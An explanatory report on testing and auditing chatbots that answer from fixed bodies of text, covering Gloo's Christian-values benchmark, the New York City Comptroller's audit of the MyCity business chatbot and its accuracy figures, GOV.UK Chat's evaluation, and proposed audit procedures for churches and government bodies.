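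One question comes from someone struggling to forgive a close friend who hurt them. An answer that suggests journaling, therapy and time gets a low Christian score, while one that quotes the Letter to the Ephesians and suggests prayer gets a high one. The user never mentions being a Christian, so the low score shows that the model didn't volunteer a Christian answer, not that it would misstate Christian teaching if asked. Skytland and colleagues report that gaps in factual knowledge did not cause the decline.

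About 43% of Gloo's questions have fixed answers, but they test general knowledge as well as religion, and some come from MMLU. The benchmark also avoids disputes between denominations. This is reasonable for a test of shared Christian values, but it means the benchmark can't show whether a Catholic chatbot gives Catholic teaching where Protestants disagree.

In June 2026 Gloo tested 36 models. None scored above 78, and the average for faith was 50, according to Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* page. The gap between the two standards had narrowed, which Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026) attributes mainly to a different set of models. The report also shows that such scores can be unstable. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the fixed-answer questions about character fell from 83% to 37% in six months under the same test settings. GPT OSS 120B went from zero to scores in the 70s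 and 80s on several questions about faith. Its weights are public and fixed, so the change probably came from chance, the way a hosting company ran it, or the judges, which were versions of GPT-4o that Gloo doesn't control.

Gloo also has a commercial interest in the results. It advertises that models it tuned on Christian material beat others by more than 30 points on faith. Training a model towards the values a test rewards should raise its score, so the higher scores are little evidence that the models report Christian sources more accurately.

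Another CEFE-AI test, with about 1,300 questions on the history and doctrine of the Latter-day Saints, comes closer to measuring fidelity. Wadsworth reports that newer models did not reliably do better on it and sometimes did much worse. Wingate said in the same webinar that such tests are easier to write for traditions with a clear hierarchy of doctrine than for Buddhism or Hinduism, where a question may have no single correct answer.

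### A test that a religious or legal body could run

A church, fatwa council or government department could test a chatbot without the developer's help, as follows.

1. **Fix the versions.** Record the date of the corpus and, if possible, the version of the model and its instructions.
2. **Draw 400 ordinary questions at random** from letters, calls and chat records, after removing personal details. If the chatbot gets about 90% right, the result will be accurate to within about three points.
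3. **Add 50 questions of each difficult kind:** replaced texts, rules with exceptions, recognised disagreements, matters on which the corpus is silent, and requests for a personal ruling or an official act. Report these separately, because they don't represent ordinary use.
4. **Keep the questions from the developer** and replace a quarter of them after each round.
5. **Have two qualified people write each reference answer independently,** with passages and every recognised position. A third person settles any differences.
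6. **Have two people grade 200 answers from each system** without knowing which system wrote them. Use a judge model for the rest only if it agrees with the graders about as well as they agree with each other, and have people check a random sample of the answers it passes.
7. **Publish the shares of right, wrong and refused answers** with their 95% intervals, the graders' level of agreement and every serious error. Decide before the test what rate of serious error would stop the service.
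8. **Repeat the test whenever the model, instructions or corpus change.** Have the judge grade some old answers again each time, to check that its standards haven't moved.

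## Audits of government chatbots in use

A test before release shows how a chatbot answers the questions its testers chose. Once the public is using it, auditors can also see how people word their questions, which ones go unanswered, and whether the operator calculates its own figures fairly. Public documents describe two government chatbots in enough detail to show what auditing after release adds. New York City's chatbot ran for more than two years, and an outside auditor examined it shortly before the city removed it. Britain's GOV.UK Chat is still running, and most of the evidence about it comes from the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds it.

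### New York City's chatbot from launch to removal

The New York chatbot answered questions about opening and running a business. It was part of MyCity, a portal that Mayor Eric Adams promised would bring all city services together. The chatbot went live in September 2023, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), and the city announced it that October. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the foundational work on it reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

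In March 2024 The Markup and THE CITY, a non-profit local newsroom, published the results of their own tests. Besides telling employers that they could take workers' tips, the chatbot said that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is illegal except in rare circumstances. It also said that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage. The city's commissioner for small business services had said "That can't happen to government" after bringing up Air Canada's chatbot at a panel discussion the same month.

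The Markup reported that the city left the chatbot online and strengthened the warnings. The city now described it on the page as a beta product, still in testing, and told users not to treat its replies as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked, the chatbot said people could use it for professional business advice.

Entrepreneur found that within about a week the chatbot was answering some of the published questions correctly. But it still told shops that they could go cashless and gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour instead of $16. Lincoln Daily News' *New York City defends AI chatbot* reports the same two errors.

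By September 2024 the city had moved the MyCity chatbot from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024), a record of a city council hearing. In March 2025 the city extended it from business to city services in general by adding articles from 311, the city's information line. After those changes, the reporters' earlier findings were a poor guide to what the chatbot would tell people, and it needed new testing.

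The Comptroller, an elected official who audits city agencies, published an audit on 30 December 2025. A few weeks later the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" while looking for savings to close a $12 billion budget gap. By 4 February 2026 the city had taken it down and posted a notice that the beta test had ended. The mayor's spokesperson told The Markup that a member of the transition team had seen the two newsrooms' reporting and suggested that cutting the chatbot could save money. The 2024 reporting therefore seems to have contributed more to the removal than the audit did.

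### What the Comptroller's auditors found

The auditors examined all of MyCity, which had cost more than $100 million, so the chatbot was a small part of their work. They asked the chatbot ordinary questions about city procedures, questions it had gotten wrong according to press reports, inappropriate questions, and questions in languages other than English. They also read users' feedback and the weekly performance reports of the Office of Technology and Innovation, which ran the chatbot.

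The auditors found an inconsistency by asking the same question twice. They asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from its property line. The chatbot replied that it had no information and that it only knew about New York City government topics. When they repeated the question word for word, it gave a detailed answer. If the test had asked each question only once, the chatbot would have passed or failed this one depending on which answer it happened to give.

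Small changes in wording had similar effects. The chatbot gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but answered in detail when the auditors moved "kid" to the end. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors warn that this may disadvantage people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language. Officials who write test questions tend to spell correctly, so their tests are unlikely to reveal the problem.

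The technology office acknowledged the inconsistencies and explained that generative AI doesn't always produce the same information. The auditors replied that, under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, AI systems should be reliable and consistent across circumstances. The office's explanation is reasonable for differences in phrasing, since two differently worded answers can both be right. But chance shouldn't determine whether a restaurant owner gets any answer about trash.

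One of the office's weekly reports listed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, 23 of which it had failed to answer. Five of those 23 were about childcare services, and others were about who the mayor was. The auditors don't explain how the office chose the 48, so the chatbot may not have failed on almost half of all questions. Users asked just over 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, or about 250 a week, so 23 failures would be about 9% of a typical week's questions.

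The refusals may have been a side effect of earlier fixes. The Markup noticed that, after its 2024 tests, the city appeared to have narrowed the questions the chatbot would answer. A filter strict enough to stop bad legal advice could also have blocked questions about trash collection and cash assistance. Nobody has shown that this happened, but an operator who reran only the old test questions would see fewer errors and could miss the new refusals.

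The auditors don't say how many questions they asked or list them all, and they caution that their results can't be generalized to all the chatbot's answers. Their examples show that the chatbot was inconsistent, but not how often. They also retested errors from press reports, but they give no results for housing vouchers, cashless shops or the minimum wage. Readers therefore can't tell whether the chatbot had stopped giving illegal advice by 2025.

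### How the denominator changed the accuracy rate

The technology office claimed that the chatbot's answers were more than 95% accurate every week. The auditors recalculated the figures for August 2025 without regrading any answers and got between 84.8% and 92.7%. They divided by the number of questions users had asked, whereas the office had divided by the number of prompts it had "recorded", which was smaller.

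The office had also left answers that it marked "Room for Improvement" out of its accuracy rate. To see how much such choices can matter, suppose that in one week users ask 250 questions and the office records replies to 225 of them. It grades 204 replies as accurate, 11 as "Room for Improvement" and 10 as wrong.

| Accurate replies as a share of | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded replies, without those marked "Room for Improvement" | 204 ÷ 214 | 95% |
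| All recorded replies | 204 ÷ 225 | 91% |
| All questions asked | 204 ÷ 250 | 82% |

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how many questions the office left out. If the auditors kept its count of accurate answers, then:

accuracy on all questions = claimed accuracy × (questions recorded ÷ questions asked)

Elsewhere in its reply, the office put its accuracy at 95% to 99%. At that accuracy, the lowest August figure, 84.8%, would mean that 86% to 89% of questions were recorded (0.848 ÷ 0.99 to 0.848 ÷ 0.95) and that more than one in ten were missing from the office's calculation.

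Whether that was misleading depends on what the missing questions were. It is reasonable to leave out blank messages, insults and requests for recipes, but not legitimate questions that got no reply, because the chatbot failed to help the people who asked them. The 84.8% figure may be too low, since the auditors don't break down the missing questions, but it may also be too high, since the office alone decided which answers were accurate.

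The dispute over users' ratings was also about denominators. Of the 70 people who clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" in July and August, 50 chose "thumbs down", so the auditors reported 71% negative feedback. The office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses. Both figures can be based on the same clicks, since 50 is about 2.3% of 2,200. Neither shows how many users were dissatisfied. The office's percentage counts everyone who didn't click as satisfied, while the auditors' covers only the 3% who clicked, and annoyed users may be more likely to click.

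In its full reply, printed with the audit (New York City Comptroller, 2025), the office also claimed "nearly zero hallucinations". It defined a hallucination as an answer that was false or fabricated, went beyond the chatbot's two collections of text, or was detached from the facts or context. A chatbot could wrongly decline 23 questions without hallucinating under this definition, so the claim could be true and still be weak evidence of how well the service works.

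In its reply, the office objected that the auditors lacked the technical expertise to assess MyCity and had judged it by an outdated model of project management. The office rejected all seven recommendations, including one for structured attempts to provoke inaccurate or inconsistent answers. It said it already did such testing, but the evidence it supplied was a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The office's August 2025 report listed no inconsistent answers, although the auditors found some by asking questions twice. According to a summary by the New York City Comptroller (2025), the office chose not to make any changes.

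### How GDS evaluates GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service judges GOV.UK Chat by six criteria it defined, and requires each new version to improve at least one without making the others worse. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* summarises the results of the chatbot's two public pilots.

| Criterion | What GDS requires | Figure in the summary of the pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Answers keep strictly to the GOV.UK text retrieved | None |
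| Relevance and answer rate | Answers address the question, and the chatbot handles out-of-scope questions correctly | Answers 88% of in-scope questions |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact matches GOV.UK | 90% |
| Factual completeness | Answers include all necessary details | None |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | None |
| Reputational safety | The chatbot avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content | Blocked all 508 attempts to misuse it |

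New York's chatbot failed most visibly on reliability, so the missing reliability figure matters. GDS could easily produce one by asking its chatbot the same questions several times.

The Government Digital Service evaluates GOV.UK Chat with software that uses a language model to judge the chatbot's answers against ideal ones. Content designers and subject specialists also read conversations and score them. During the web pilot, specialists from the tax authority scored answers too, according to the Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). Staff from elsewhere in government, including the AI Security Institute, try to make the system misbehave, which is known as red-teaming. Since release, automated monitoring has flagged possible problems for people to review.

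GDS has tested the chatbot on steadily different groups of people, with a different model each time.

| Test | Users | Questions | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited pilot, late 2023 | 1,000 invited | Not published | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Web pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136, recruited through business pages | 23,838 | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini |
| App pilot, October 2025 | 641 | 2,670 | Claude Sonnet 4 |

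The staff scored 1,084 questions and answers from the web pilot, less than 5% of the total, and reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from the app pilot. GDS does not explain how it chose either sample. Random samples of this size would estimate accuracy well, but if GDS picked conversations that looked interesting or troublesome, the accuracy estimates could be too high or too low.

Reading real conversations revealed a problem much like New York's. Some users of the web pilot got no answer because they phrased questions in ways the chatbot couldn't answer with confidence. GDS responded by letting it ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. Its engineers also refuse to write fixes for particular questions, because the site has hundreds of thousands of pages and an improvement has to work across all of them. This is a better policy than correcting individual answers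 after newspapers report them.

In interviews, some users of GOV.UK Chat thought that answers from GOV.UK could not be inaccurate, that any mistake would come from their own bad question, or that they would notice an error themselves. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) says the team responded by explaining hallucination to new users and presenting it as a risk of all generative AI.

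The app has since cut these explanations to three short screens, one of which warns that AI can make mistakes and encourages people to check the sources. In *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), the Government Digital Service says it aims to be upfront about the "small, unavoidable risk of inaccuracy". But one answer in ten falls short of the accuracy standard, which is a larger risk than "small" suggests. An audit could test the shorter warning by asking people who have used the app how often they think its answers are wrong.

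### What the rise from 76% to 90% measures

GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76%, its "earliest benchmark", to 90% across all topics. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for content published on the site. Answers that cover only part of a question often fail, so many of the 10% that fall short are incomplete rather than false. This standard is demanding, but it combines accuracy with completeness, which GDS lists as a separate criterion. Separate figures for false and incomplete answers would be more useful, because a false statement about tax usually does more harm than a missing detail.

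GDS does not state which tests produced the 76% and 90% figures. The 90% probably comes from the app pilot, the most recent pilot before GDS published the figure. The source of the 76% is less clear, because a government minister, Vallance (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that answers in the November 2023 pilot were accurate 80% of the time. If 76% was the earliest benchmark, it may come from an internal test before that pilot, or GDS may have rescored the early answers by a stricter standard.

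We can't tell how much of the 14-point rise reflects a better chatbot without knowing the tests. GDS changed the model and improved the search, both of which should help. But the web pilot was for business users, while the 90% covers all topics, and questions about passports may be easier than questions about VAT. The cleanest comparison would have the same people grade the old and new versions on the same questions.

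The denominator needs care here too. If the 90% accuracy and 88% answer rate describe the same questions, then 90% must be a share of the answers given, since a chatbot that answers 88% of questions can't answer 90% of them accurately. (The exception would be if GDS counts some refusals as accurate.) The share of in-scope questions that get an accurate answer is then:

0.88 × 0.90 = 0.79

GOV.UK Chat would give either no answer or one that falls short of the standard to about one in-scope question in five. New York's chatbot scored at least 84.8% when the auditors counted every question, but that doesn't show it is better, because New York's technology office judged its own chatbot's answers by a standard that neither it nor the auditors published. An answer that passed there might well have failed the standard used for GOV.UK Chat.

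User satisfaction barely changed while reported accuracy rose. In the app pilot, 73% of survey respondents found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, close to the results of the 2023 pilot. The app survey had only 45 responses, so the share who found the chatbot useful could plausibly be from 59% to 84%, and the two pilots had different groups of users. Still, an operator relying on satisfaction surveys would have had little sign that the answers were improving, and might also miss a decline.

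Outside checks on the accuracy figure are limited. Lloyd (2026), another minister, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that the Government Digital Service (GDS) uses "independent evaluation", but did not name an evaluator or give a result. The AI Security Institute, which worked on misuse and safety, is also part of the government. GDS says its chatbot scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but gives no figures for those assistants. The test by LITRG was independent, but it was small and covered only tax. Since the launch, GDS has said only that performance matches the recent pilot.

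### A procedure for auditing a live chatbot

An auditor needs the logs, a copy of the corpus as it stood on each date, and an ordinary user's account. Operators may already have much of this. The Government Digital Service says it keeps questions, answers and details of the model's responses for 12 months. By September 2024, more than a year before the Comptroller's audit appeared, New York's technology office was collecting data on the questions people asked and the accuracy of the replies (citymeetings.nyc, *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity*, 2024).

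An auditor could take 50 questions from the chatbot's logs and ask each one ten times over several weeks. Half of the attempts would keep the user's wording, and the rest would vary the spelling, capitalization, word order or language. If the chatbot answers a question badly one time in five, asking it once has a 20% chance of exposing the fault, while asking it ten times has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

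For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading general chatbots every day for ten weeks. Staff graded the answers to 22 questions by hand on criteria including accuracy, timeliness and consistency. Consistency and accuracy need separate scores because a chatbot can give the same wrong figure for the minimum wage every time. The chatbots were often right, but sometimes gave outdated information as current or presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Asking the same questions daily helps an operator date a change in the answers and trace it to a particular update.

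**A random sample of the logs.** The sample should come from everything users sent, including questions that the chatbot declined or a filter blocked. Refusals are rare, so the auditor should read extra ones and then weight the results. Suppose a chatbot answered 9,000 of 10,000 questions and declined 1,000. The auditor reads 200 of each and finds that 10% of the answers were bad and 40% of the refusals were unjustified. The overall failure rate is:

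0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%

Combining the two samples would give 100 failures out of 400, or 25%, because refusals would be heavily overrepresented. Conversations with a "thumbs down" are worth reading to find faults, but they can't show how common the faults are.

Two specialists should grade each answer against the text in force on the day the user received it. GOV.UK Chat's search index updates whenever a page changes, so a reviewer who checks an old answer against today's page could mark it wrong only because the law has since changed. The reviewers should also record the likely cause of each failure, such as a missing page, a failed search, a misreading by the model or an overly strict filter, because each needs a different fix. If grading takes five minutes per answer, two people can review 400 answers in about 67 hours of combined work, which is feasible for a government department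 and probably for many churches.

An operator that publishes only percentages can use the most flattering denominator, even by accident. If it publishes the counts too, anyone can calculate the rate that matters to them. The table combines invented totals with GOV.UK Chat's published rates.

| Count for one month | Number |
|---|---|
| Questions received | 10,000 |
| Questions in scope | 8,000 |
| In-scope questions answered | 7,040 |
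| Answers reviewed, chosen at random | 1,000 |
| Reviewed answers that were accurate | 900 |

A reader can calculate from these figures that 90% of answers were accurate, and that the chatbot accurately answered about 79% of in-scope questions and about 63% of all questions received. The 63% figure would be an unfair measure of quality if the 2,000 questions that the operator defined as out of scope were about recipes, but it would be important if they were about benefits.

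New York replaced its chatbot's model and later added the whole 311 collection. Each change could have fixed some answers and broken others, so auditors should test the chatbot again after changes like these. The test should include every error that users, journalists or auditors have reported, along with similar questions. For example, if the chatbot now gives the right minimum wage, the auditor should also ask about overtime. For a corpus that changes daily, a small monthly test is more practical than one after each edit.

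The auditor should also test the operator's monitoring, for example by finding a question that gets contradictory answers, asking it several times and checking whether the next weekly report mentions it. The New York report for August 2025 would have failed this test.

A chatbot's poor score is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the alternatives are. Canada's Auditor General asked the tax agency's chatbot, Charlie, six questions and found only two of its answers accurate, while other public AI tools answered five of the six accurately, according to a committee transcript on openparliament.ca. Six questions are too few for a reliable rate, and Charlie followed fixed rules instead of generating text, so the result doesn't transfer to generative systems like GOV.UK Chat. The same audit found that the agency's telephone staff gave accurate answers to fewer than one in five callers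 who asked about personal income tax, as Escoto reports, so a taxpayer who phoned instead of using Charlie could have fared even worse.

GDS found its chatbot faster and easier to use than browsing the site, and comparable to the site's own search, but this comparison only covers convenience. To compare accuracy, GDS could give the same tax problems to people who use the chatbot, the search or the telephone, and count how many in each group reach the right answer.

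### Applying the procedure to religious chatbots

Published studies of religious systems contain parts of such an audit. Ang had unusually good access to Magisterium AI's internal material and user feedback, but people who send feedback are not a random sample of users. Ansari's developers had people check only 34 answers for hallucinations. Fanar-Sadiq received roughly one rating for every 300 uses, an even smaller share than in New York. None of these studies reports that an outside reviewer sampled users' conversations at random and counted the questions that went unanswered.

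The procedure would need some changes for a religious chatbot. People tell it about their marriages, doubts and sins, so reading its logs is more intrusive than reading questions about parking permits. An operator could ask users for permission and remove names and places before reviewers see anything, although people with the most sensitive questions would probably be the most likely to refuse. Volunteers could ask invented questions about some of those subjects, but they wouldn't write the way a distressed person does. If the service claims to cover several schools of Islamic law, the reviewers would also have to come from more than one, because a Hanafi reviewer might mark a sound Maliki answer as wrong.

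Getting the authority to audit a chatbot is harder than working out how to do it. The Comptroller could audit MyCity because the city's charter gives the office that power, and even then the agency rejected every recommendation. The Catholic Church does not own Magisterium AI, and a fatwa council in Cairo has no control over a research institute in Qatar, so an outside audit would depend on the operator's consent. But operators want religious leaders' endorsement. Before giving it, a bishop could ask for a random sample of the chatbot's conversations and permission to publish the results of auditing them.
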